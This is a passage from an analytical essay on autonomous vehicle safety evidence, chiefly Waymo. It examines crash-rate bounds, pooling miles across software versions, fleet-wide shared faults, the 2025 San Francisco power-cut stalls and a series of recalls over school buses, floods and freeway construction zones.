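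Among more severe crashes, the ratio may have moved the other way. If Waymo's three serious crashes include the deaths in San Francisco and Tempe, two of the three were fatal, compared with about one in ten for human drivers. At the human rate, that would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. Three crashes are far too few to rely on, and the count could omit some serious injuries because police reports are missing. Still, a higher share of deaths is plausible, because when a car rarely causes crashes, other people cause most of the crashes it is in, and some of them are driving extremely fast. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them.

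Henry Liu, the Michigan engineer, suggests that the ratio could also worsen because robotaxi passengers may not wear seat belts. In the crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed, five of the 33 occupied Waymos had at least one passenger without a belt.

The bigger worry is that a machine will make mistakes people don't make. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't cleared for freeways onto US 101, near the Golden Gate Bridge, in the rain. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp. More than two minutes later an SUV tried to get round it and hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. They could easily have died, and even if they had, Waymo's published comparison would have left the crash out because nothing touched the Waymo.

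Such a failure could have little effect on the injury crash rate. In 100 million miles, human drivers have about 377 injury crashes and 2.2 fatal ones on these benchmarks. A fleet with 82% fewer of both would have about 67 injury crashes and 0.4 fatal ones. If that fleet also had a fault that caused one fatal crash every 50 million miles, its injury crashes would rise to 69, which is still 82% fewer than for human drivers, but its fatal crashes would rise to 2.4, which is more than human drivers have.

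A fault that frequent is very unlikely given Waymo's record, because it would probably have caused about five fatal crashes by now. A fault half as frequent could still exist. Fatal crashes would then be about 36% below the human rate, and the injury figures would not show that the fleet had lost more than half of its advantage over human drivers.

### When the software changes

All of these bounds assume that the next mile is like the previous ones. This is untrue for a robotaxi, because the company keeps changing the software. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a federal filing from March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo was running "Version 10". Platform Aeronaut lists "Version 11" for a crash that Waymo reported in June.

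Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" and count miles from zero after major updates, because bad software could make a safe fleet dangerous overnight. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars were driving past stopped school buses, and Missy Cummings suggested that a flawed update might be responsible. Waymo declined to address her suggestion directly. Victor replied that every major update goes through "rigorous testing and readiness review". That is reasonable, but it means confidence in a new version comes largely from testing and only partly from the miles older versions drove.

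Waymo pools the miles from all its versions. It argues that recent miles make up most of the total and that separating them by version would weaken the statistics. It also notes that researchers routinely group emergency braking systems from several manufacturers. That case is less worrying, though, because a bad braking system would be in only some of the cars on the road.

Waymo could reset the count for injuries, since the spring quarter of 2026 alone was enough to show a large reduction. For deaths, a reset would discard nearly all the evidence. At 4 million miles a week, the fleet drives 52 million miles in a quarter, and human drivers would have about 1.1 fatal involvements over that distance. Even if Waymo had none, the upper limit on its rate would be 2.6 times the human rate. Bringing that limit down to the human rate would take 136 million miles without a fatal involvement. A fleet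 of 20,000 cars could drive that far in about five weeks, but a dangerous version would be carrying the public during that time.

Giving older miles less weight would be better than either pooling all the miles or restarting the count after each update. Most updates leave most of the driving unchanged, so restarting discards relevant evidence. Pooling assumes that no update has introduced a serious defect. The right weight depends on how much has changed, which outsiders can't tell from a version number. With learned components, even the engineers may find it hard to tell, because retraining a network to fix one behaviour can alter others.

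*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* defends the unrealistic assumption that nothing changes for a more limited purpose. A safety claim that fails even under that assumption is certainly too optimistic. The 3/n bound is therefore more useful for rejecting safety claims than for supporting them.

### When every car has the same fault

The bounds also assume that crashes happen independently. Human drivers come close to meeting this assumption, since one person's bad judgement doesn't spread to other drivers. But robotaxis from the same company share software, and often maps and data connections. In April 2026 Baidu's Apollo Go service appeared to shut down suddenly in Wuhan. Its cars stopped all over the city, including on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI. Regulators also treat the fleet as one driver. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California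 freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the order covered the company's cars across the state after they ran into trouble at freeway construction zones.

Suppose Waymo reaches 20,000 cars, which drive about 1.4 billion miles a year. Human drivers would be involved in fatal crashes about 31 times over that distance. If Waymo's rate is 82% lower, its cars would be involved five or six times, about 25 fewer a year. Now suppose a fault makes all 10,000 cars on the road one evening misjudge something at once, and one in every hundred has a fatal crash before the company can stop the fleet. Those 100 fatal crashes would equal the number the fleet would avoid in four years.

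If this happened once a century, the fleet would still be far safer than human drivers, but if it happened every four years, the entire benefit would be gone. The mileage record can't distinguish between these rates, because the risk of a fault that strikes every car together has to be estimated from how long the whole fleet has run without one, not from how many miles it has driven. Waymo's driverless mileage record goes back less than six years, so even with no such disaster in that time, the 3/n upper limit is about one every two years.

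Companies can reduce the danger by sending each update to a few cars first, which catches faults that appear quickly. This helps less with a fault that stays hidden until an outside event triggers it in many cars at once, as the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 did when it stranded Waymos at junctions across the city. A bigger fleet doesn't produce the missing evidence any sooner. Five times as many cars drive five times as many miles in a year, but they still add only one year to the record, and each shared fault can reach five times as many cars.

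## Failures inside the envelope that crash rates do not count

During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, a stalled Waymo held up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo's crash comparison counts only collisions, so it leaves out delays like this.

- **Was the car inside its declared envelope?** If it was outside, better enforcement of the limits might fix the problem. If it was inside, the limits gave no protection.
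- **Would a human driver have found the situation ordinary?** If so, people's own sense of what is difficult is a poor guide to where the software will fail.
- **Does it enter the crash statistics?** If it does, the 82% reduction in injury crashes already allows for it.
- **How bad could it have been?** The actual harm depends partly on luck, such as who was waiting for the ambulance.

Here are the answers for four incidents, though the accounts of the middle two are very thin.

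| Incident | Inside the envelope? | Ordinary for a human driver? | In the crash statistics? | How bad could it have been? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco power cut, December 2025 | Yes | One dark traffic light is; hundreds at once are not | Only if something hit a stalled car | Deaths from delayed ambulances and fire engines |
| Police stop with guns drawn | Probably | Rare, but easy to understand | No | Someone shot |
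| Ambulance blocked in Austin, March 2026 | Probably | Yes | No | Death of a shooting victim |
| Child struck in Santa Monica, January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, as one injury crash | Death of a child |

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of the city. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. Waymo told the state regulator that some lights had failed by noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm the requests rose well above their usual volume and answers took longer.

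A small rise in demand can cause a backlog. Suppose 70 agents take 30 seconds over each question, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If the cars send 135 a minute, most get a quick answer. If they send 145, the queue grows by five a minute, and after an hour 300 cars are waiting, each for about two minutes.

Waymo's cars stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times during the outage, according to company data reported by The Voice of San Francisco. One car can stall several times, so accounts that describe these stoppages as more than 1,500 stalled cars may overstate the number of cars. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to undo if remote staff deal with each car separately.

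SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services. One delayed the ambulance, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. Waymo says its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 stalled cars, and that emergency crews had to move a car themselves in two cases. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo told regulators that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". That may well be right, but San Francisco told the same regulators that its own records couldn't show the full effect on emergency response.

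The cause was a safety measure that no longer suited the size of the fleet. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced the confirmation checks early on, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The software had handled dark traffic lights before, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But more cars than before met dark lights at the same time, and the good record in smaller outages gave no warning that this would be a problem.

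Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. If so, the power cut is weak evidence against the learned parts of the system, which seem to have recognised that the traffic lights were out. The incident still shows that an assessor has to examine the whole service, including the staff and the phone line.

Waymo has since given its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively". It also revised its response to power cuts, gave its hotline staff more training and began to sort urgent problems from minor ones. A state law required companies, from July 2026, to let emergency crews reach a human operator within 30 seconds. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives wouldn't say how long the stalled cars had obstructed traffic or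 when the company would have more capacity to respond. The software change could reduce stalls but increase collisions, because staff will catch fewer bad decisions at junctions if cars ask for confirmation less often.

An earthquake would be a much harder test than the December outage. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which the cars need to reach remote staff. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after Waymo mishandled a blackout, regulators would be "derelict" not to demand proof that it could handle an earthquake.

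### A police stop and a blocked ambulance

Zipper mentions a Waymo that drove through an active crime scene where police had their guns drawn. He doesn't explain why the car went in, and he reports no injury and no later change by the company.

Few drivers have come across such a scene, but nearly all would know to keep away, because they learned what a drawn gun means outside of driving. A robotaxi may detect every person and vehicle there and still lack that knowledge, like the car that meets the man with the clipboard in Sacramento. "Ordinary for a human driver" therefore has to include situations that are rare on the road but easy to understand.

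On 1 March 2026, a Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting, according to KQED's report on the San Francisco hearing. The report doesn't give the length of the delay, its cause, the effect on any patient or any later change by Waymo. Human drivers get in the way of ambulances too, but nobody publishes a rate for them or for robotaxis, so we can't tell whether robotaxis do it more often.

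San Francisco's fire and emergency departments have proposed sending the city's "avoid the area" alerts to Waymo's software, which would keep cars away from emergency scenes and might help in both kinds of case. Waymo's representative couldn't commit to this at the hearing. Alerts would also come too late for a police stop that began a minute earlier.

### The child in Santa Monica

The best-documented case is a crash on 23 January 2026, which two federal agencies are investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 am, in clear weather, a Waymo dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school and turned, empty, into a side street. Five vehicles were queueing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the road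 between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She had minor injuries and didn't need to go to hospital. A remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. Waymo's model predicts that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The difference matters because an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

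However, the model's comparison begins when the child appears, so it takes the 17 mph as given. Many careful drivers would already have slowed down beside a line of cars outside a school. NHTSA opened its investigation with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which focuses on whether the car showed appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby.

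Cars that brake equally hard over the same distance lose the same amount from the square of their speed. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6, a loss of 289 − 36 = 253. At 15 mph, the square of its speed would have been only 225, so it would have stopped before reaching the girl. At 25 mph, it would have hit her at about 19 mph. The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Both sides can cite this crash, because the Waymo was driving well below the limit and braked very well, but approaching only 2 mph slower might have prevented the collision.

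The Safety Board's account, dated 3 March, gives no probable cause, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion since. In its statement, Waymo says the crash demonstrates the value of its system and announces no changes. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, federal records show one earlier contact between a Waymo and a child.

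The crash is included in the statistics, but it has the same weight as a rear-end collision that leaves someone with a sore neck. Waymo had seven injury crashes with pedestrians by June 2026, against an expected 93, so its cars are clearly good at not hitting pedestrians. But that comparison covers all streets at all hours, so it can't show whether the cars slow down enough around schools, where a mistake is most likely to hurt a child.

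### Zipper and Piper on strange failures

Zipper argues that self-driving cars make mistakes people wouldn't, and cites the police stop and the power cut among his examples. He quotes Henry Liu's estimate that "like 95%" of the situations in which an automated vehicle crashes or its system disengages are routine for a human driver.

Liu gives no data for the figure, and it is compatible with software that has trouble in the same situations as people do. Most driving is routine, so most of any driver's failures will happen in routine situations. Suppose 99% of situations are routine for people and 95% of the software's failures happen in them. The other 5% of failures then happen in just 1% of situations, so the software fails about five times as often in hard situations as in routine ones. The incidents themselves are better evidence for Zipper's point, since it is difficult to imagine an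 attentive person driving into an armed police stop.

Kelsey Piper replied in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. She asks how often self-driving cars do something dangerous that a person wouldn't, compared with how often they do something safe that a person wouldn't, and answers that Waymos put people in harm's way 80% to 90% less often than human drivers do. She also objects that Zipper treats all robotaxis as one group, although Cruise's record is little help in deciding whether a city should allow Waymo.

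Piper's reply succeeds as an argument about average harm. Zipper concludes that nobody knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash than a human-driven one, and a list of strange mistakes can't support that conclusion against a measured crash rate. But Piper's figures count only crashes and insurance claims. The police stop and the blocked ambulances involved no known collision, so her percentages don't include the kind of event Zipper described.

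Counting those events probably wouldn't change the answer. Waymo's fleet had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had. To cancel that, its cars would have had to cause about 55 serious injuries or deaths that the crash data missed. The known obstructions of emergency crews, at least three in San Francisco and one in Austin, would fall far short of that number even if each had led to a death. The margin is much smaller for deaths alone.

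Crashes are also much better documented than these other failures. Timothy Lee of Understanding AI told Piper that nothing obvious was missing from Waymo's crash data, but there is no comparable public file of stalls, blocked emergency vehicles or entries into police scenes. People mostly learn about these from reporters and city officials, who notice the dramatic ones. Teoh and colleagues caution that high-profile incidents may not represent the wider record. One reader commented under Piper's article that missing data on remote assistance affect how we should judge Waymo's future but not its record so far, and the same is true of missing data on stalls.

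To judge whether strange failures forecast severe ones, it helps to separate how often the cars fail from how often a failure does harm. In the power cut, 1,593 stoppages led to three known obstructions of emergency crews, or about one in 530. A stalled car is usually just a nuisance, because nobody urgently needs that piece of road. After an earthquake, far more people would urgently need it. If the number of stalls tripled and each was 20 times as likely to block an emergency vehicle, three obstructions would become 180, even if the cars drove no worse.

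It also matters whether the car detects the problem. At the dark traffic lights the cars stopped and requested help, so the immediate risk was low, and more staff or fewer requests could reduce the remaining risk. The car at the police stop apparently drove on, as did the cars that passed stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports a federal recall query into 2,895 vehicles over the school bus cases. These failures are more worrying because no safeguard comes into play and only luck determines what is in front of the car. Cruise's car made the same kind of error when it dragged a pedestrian. One such case can't establish how often strange mistakes lead to severe harm, but it does mean that an absence of injuries isn't a good reason to dismiss them.

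### What a low crash rate says about competence

Waymo argues on its safety page that its crash rates wouldn't be so much lower than human drivers' if its system couldn't handle many of the challenging situations people meet over a lifetime. It says that its fleet, driving millions of miles a week, regularly meets pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars and drivers who run red lights.

This argument is strong for common dangers. If a hard situation comes up once every 100,000 miles, Waymo's fleet would have met it about 2,700 times over 271.3 million miles. The fleet had about 183 injury crashes of all kinds, so it must have come through at least 93% of those encounters without an injury crash.

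The argument provides almost no evidence about rare dangers, for the same reason that a low injury rate can hide a rare fatal fault. A situation that arises once every 50 million miles would account for only about five of the 183 crashes, even if the cars had caused an injury every time. Waymo's wording reflects this limit. The company asks whether autonomous vehicles can handle "all" of the challenging situations that people handle, but concludes only that they can handle "many" of them.

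The argument also assumes that a car that mishandles a situation will crash. If only one mistake in a thousand leads to an injury, the cars could have mishandled all 2,700 encounters in the first example and had only about three injury crashes. Mistakes lead to injury much more often than that when another driver runs a red light, so Waymo's inference works well for its own examples. It works badly for an armed police stop, because a car can drive through one without hitting anything.

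## Whether repairs after each failure make the fleet safer against the next one

An operator can learn from a failure that hurts nobody by working out what went wrong and repairing it before it happens again. A fleet repaired this way after each failure should get safer. How much safer depends on how many kinds of failure remain and how wide a range of situations each repair covers.

### How the find-and-fix cycle works

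Waymo's find-and-fix cycle begins when the company learns of a failure, either by monitoring its own cars or from traffic citations, bystanders' videos or regulators. Its Field Safety Committee reviews the event and can restrict the cars the same day. Engineers look for the cause, change the software, test the change and send it to the fleet in stages. A separate Safety Board decides whether to conduct a recall. Because Waymo owns the whole fleet and updates the software itself, no car has to go to a garage. The update sometimes happens weeks before Waymo files the recall report. The company then checks whether the failure recurs.

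An operator can repair a failure by changing the driver, meaning the software and the maps and remote staff that support it, or by shrinking the envelope so that the cars no longer go where the failure happened. Shrinking the envelope is quicker and doesn't require knowing the cause. It also removes every other hazard that exists only in the excluded conditions, including undiscovered ones, but the operator loses some of its service. Changing the driver keeps the service running, but the repair may not cover situations slightly different from the one that prompted it.

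### When the cycle converges

Suppose a fleet meets hazards as often as Koopman's hypothetical car, once every million miles, and engineers completely fix each kind of hazard after its first appearance. If one kind of hazard occurs on average once every T miles, the chance that the fleet still hasn't met it after n miles is e^(−n/T). The table applies this formula to two fleets that start with the same risk and drive 271 million miles.

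| | 100 kinds of hazard | 10,000 kinds of hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind occurs once in | 100 million miles | 10 billion miles |
| Kinds met and fixed | 93 | 267 |
| Share of the risk removed | 93% | 2.7% |
| Distance between events afterwards | 15 million miles | 1.03 million miles |
| Miles needed to halve the risk | 69 million | 6.9 billion |
| New kinds met in the first 27 million miles | 24 | 27 |
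| New kinds met in the last 27 million miles | 2 | 26 |

Repairs quickly reduce the risk for the fleet with 100 kinds of failure. With 10,000 kinds, engineers make almost three times as many repairs but hardly change the risk. Even a fleet of 20,000 cars would need five years to halve it.

Real hazards vary in frequency, so early progress can be misleading. Suppose half the risk comes from 50 common kinds of hazard and half from 5,000 rare ones. Repairs made over the first 271 million miles would cut the risk by 48%, so the repairs would appear to be working. Repairs over the next 271 million would cut the remaining risk by only about 8%, because the common hazards would be nearly gone. Koopman warned in 2018 about this ceiling, which arises when the distribution of hazards has a heavy tail, meaning that rare kinds together make up a large share of the total risk.

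Statisticians use the Good–Turing estimate to gauge how much of the tail of rare events remains unseen. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It divides the number of kinds of event seen exactly once by the total number of events to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new kind.

If a kind of hazard occurs at a rate of r per mile, a fleet has a chance of rn·e^(−rn) of meeting it exactly once in n miles. The chance of not meeting it at all is e^(−rn), so on average it contributes r·e^(−rn) to the rate of unseen hazards. That contribution equals the chance of meeting it exactly once, divided by n. Adding up over all kinds, the number met exactly once, divided by the miles driven, therefore estimates the combined rate of all the kinds not yet met.

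If neither fleet in the table repaired anything, each would have about 271 events. In the fleet with 100 kinds of failure, about 18 kinds would have appeared exactly once, accounting for 7% of the events. In the other fleet, about 264 kinds would have appeared exactly once, accounting for 97%. Each percentage matches the true share of that fleet's risk that comes from kinds of failure not yet seen.

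Repairs complicate the estimate because they prevent repeats. If engineers fix each kind of failure after it first occurs, every kind occurs exactly once, and the formula gives 100% for both fleets. The current rate of first-time failures is then the better measure. In the table, it falls from 24 to 2 for one fleet and stays almost level for the other.

An outsider would need a log of hazardous events, including those without a collision, to tell the two cases apart. Each entry would need the date, the software version, the miles driven on that type of road and whether this kind of failure had happened before. The operator would also have to define the kinds of failure in advance. Otherwise it could call every failure new, so that no repair seems to have failed, or group all failures under a few broad headings, so that there seem to be few kinds of rare failure.

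A repair may fix more or less than the one kind of failure assumed here. If failures come in families of 100 kinds and each repair fixes a whole family, risk falls exactly as much for the fleet with 10,000 kinds as for the one with 100. With families of ten, repairs over 271 million miles would remove 24% of the risk. If each repair only halves the frequency of the failure it targets, even the fleet with 100 kinds keeps about 38% of its risk, rather than 7%.

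New software can also add hazards. If updates introduce one new kind of hazard every 10 million miles, and engineers fix each kind when it first appears, the fleet will eventually average one hazardous event every 10 million miles. Further repairs won't lower that rate unless updates introduce new hazards less often.

### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or began to stop for these buses, then drove on too early.

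Missy Cummings was right to suspect an update. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025. The software already had features to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and these had not caused the problem. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and made the car drive on.

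The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then went past the stop arm. In October engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. The committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and every affected car had it by 17 November. Waymo counted 12 citations and no collisions from this fault. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles.

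*School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, mentions a letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 violations in that city alone and asked the company to stop driving while children were being picked up or dropped off. That would have shrunk the envelope by a few hours a day, but the remedy in the recall filing consists only of software.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's fix for school bus safety violations was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported completing the repair.

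The repair may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the repair was complete, and about 37 school weeks passed between the repair and the opening of the query. If NHTSA's count covers that whole time, an unchanged weekly rate would put about four fifths of the incidents after the repair, so a bare majority would mean that the rate had fallen a lot. If the count stops early in 2026, the repair may have achieved very little. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total is hidden in the public filing and that the query is not a finding.

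Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but police don't cite every violation, and the first known case led to no citation. Waymos kept passing school buses after the software fix, though the later incidents may have had other causes. The fix stopped the cars from putting the flow of traffic ahead of a stop arm, which wouldn't help if the car or a remote agent misread the scene. In the case that Senator Markey's office described, a remote agent gave the car wrong information about the bus.

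### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The error was in the software's response to the water it had detected.

Waymo shrank the envelope that same day by changing its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. In May it recalled 3,791 vehicles, with this restriction as an interim remedy while engineers worked on a final one. NHTSA replied that the company still had to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

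The restriction is a sensible use of the envelope because floods are fairly predictable. If 90% of dangerous floods happen in 2% of driving hours, an operator can avoid most of the risk and keep nearly all of its service. The restriction doesn't require the car to judge the depth of water, and it works equally well for floods that look nothing like the one in April. But it depends on a forecast, so it wouldn't protect the cars from a burst water main on a dry afternoon. They would still need software that stops them when the road is flooded.

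### Closed freeway lanes

The freeway failures provide a better test, because Waymo tried both remedies more than once.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first incidents, which happened in Phoenix. One car on 11 April 2026 and five more on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars received and responded to information about closures.

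On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by a different route, driving between the cones that marked off the next lane. According to the filing, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple riding in a Waymo that sped through a construction zone that month while police chased it.

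Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. It began sending out the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported no collisions or injuries from the 13 entries into construction zones.

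Waymo recorded eight more entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. The California DMV identified three cars that drove into a closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, presumably three of the eight. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of the recall notice that Wilkins quotes. Three days later, three more cars entered freeway lanes closed with cones.

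Also on 6 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol officers running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the vehicles behind them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of it. The June software had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but the filing describes this improvement as applying when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Traffic breaks can happen anywhere on a freeway, so if the improvement applied only in construction zones, it may not have helped the officers on I-280.

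On 11 November, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both carrying the public and driverless testing. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports an emailed statement in which the DMV called the cars a hazard because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. When the order became public on 17 November, Waymo said that it had also paused freeway driving in its other markets. It called the incidents "largely isolated" and continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

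Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

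*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the closed-lane recall still had no final remedy on 30 November. The interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Before lifting the ban, the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no date for lifting the ban.

### Eight recalls compared

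The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* counts the June 2026 recall as the company's sixth, so the two November recalls are its seventh and eighth.

| Recall | What went wrong | Remedy | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Misjudged how a towed pickup would move | Software | No later recall for this |
| June 2024 | Hit a telephone pole | Software and maps | No later recall for this |
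| May 2025 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Software | No later recall for this |
| December 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | Software | Yes, though the rate may have fallen |
| May 2026 | Slowed but didn't stop for a flooded lane | Smaller envelope, with a final remedy to follow | No second recall |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | Freeway pause, then software, maps and remote help | Yes, 11 entries into closed lanes in October and November |
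| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, with a final remedy to follow | Too early to tell |
| November 2026 | Didn't stay stopped when a person was directing traffic | Software | Too early to tell |

The first three recalls were for cars hitting things. Those repairs seem to have held, which fits the fleet's very low rate of single-vehicle injury crashes. In all five later recalls, the car kept going when it should have stopped or waited. Usually a bus driver, a road crew or a police officer was telling drivers to stop, and the software misread the signal or gave something else priority.

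This makes it hard to count the kinds of failure. Classified by immediate cause, the eight recalls involve seven kinds, six of which appear once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next recall will be for something new is then 6/8, or 75%. If the recalls are instead grouped into "hits an object" and "goes when it should wait", both kinds have occurred several times and the estimate is zero. Eight recalls are far too few for a serious estimate, and Waymo decides which failures become recalls. But the broader grouping suggests that engineers may be repairing separate symptoms of one weakness.

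### Caught in time, or repaired too narrowly

Waymo can fairly say that its process caught most of these problems before anyone was hurt. Its monitoring found the first school bus case, and the company restricted its cars within a day of the flood and of the May freeway entries. The exception is the failure at a junction where someone was directing traffic by hand, which led to a recall only after a collision. Waymo describes recalls as "standard steps" in its approach to safety. Human drivers also ignore stop arms and cones, and no one can correct all of them in two weeks.

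The lack of injuries on freeways is weaker evidence than it looks. Waymo reported 24 entries into closed lanes or construction zones in 2026, none of which caused a collision. By the same reasoning as the 3/n bound, the chance of a collision could still be as high as 12% per entry. The entries also weren't independent, since all 13 in the spring happened on three days, probably because cars with the same software kept meeting the same closures. If the workers there were standing well back from the traffic, seven harmless entries are little better evidence of safety than one.

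The freeway record strongly suggests the other reading, that the repairs were too narrow. Waymo's repairs after the April entries addressed planned closures and ramp signs, but in May the cars drove between cones. Its repairs after May addressed recognition and priorities, but by October the cars were entering closed lanes again. Another failure of the same general kind came within three days of the 6 November update. It shows that the update wasn't enough, but not that the update did nothing, since the three cars involved may all have met the same closure.

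The repairs may still have helped. The November count begins on 1 October, more than three months after freeway driving resumed. If there were no entries over the summer, the June repair may have worked until something else changed. One possibility is Waymo's sixth-generation driving system, since the June recall covered only the fifth generation and the November recall covers both. An outsider would need to know how many closures the cars encountered and how many they handled correctly to measure a repair's effect. The June filing gives neither number.

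Roadworks are common, and everyone who writes an envelope knows about them. The freeway entries therefore don't resemble the fleet with 10,000 kinds of hazard, and they are poor evidence that Waymo is running into a heavy tail of rare surprises. They point to the other weakness in the cycle, which is that a repair can fail to cover close variants of the problem that prompted it. In one respect this is worse, because engineers have plenty of examples of a common hazard and can quickly check whether a repair has worked, neither of which would be true of a hazard that occurs once in 10 billion miles.

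Shrinking the envelope worked better than repairing failures one at a time. Cars that stay off freeways can't enter closed freeway lanes, whatever the signs and cones look like. If a fifth of the 10,000 kinds of hazard in the earlier example arose only on freeways, leaving freeways would remove 20% of the risk in a day, although some of that risk would return as trips moved to surface streets. Finding and fixing individual hazards removed 2.7% over 271 million miles. But the benefit of a restriction lasts only while it is in place. After each of the two spring restrictions, Waymo made changes and let its cars back onto freeways, and the cars later drove into closed lanes again.

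## What evidence is needed before a release, beyond the past record

Every software repair is also a new release, and Waymo must decide whether it is safe before any car drives unsupervised with it. The crash record can't settle this because it comes from older software, so Waymo bases the decision on its safety case.

### How Waymo approves a release

The safety case aims to show an "absence of unreasonable risk", the usual definition of safety in the industry. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo breaks this goal down by sorting hazards into three types. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into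 a car. Waymo then sets acceptance criteria for the risk that remains in each type.

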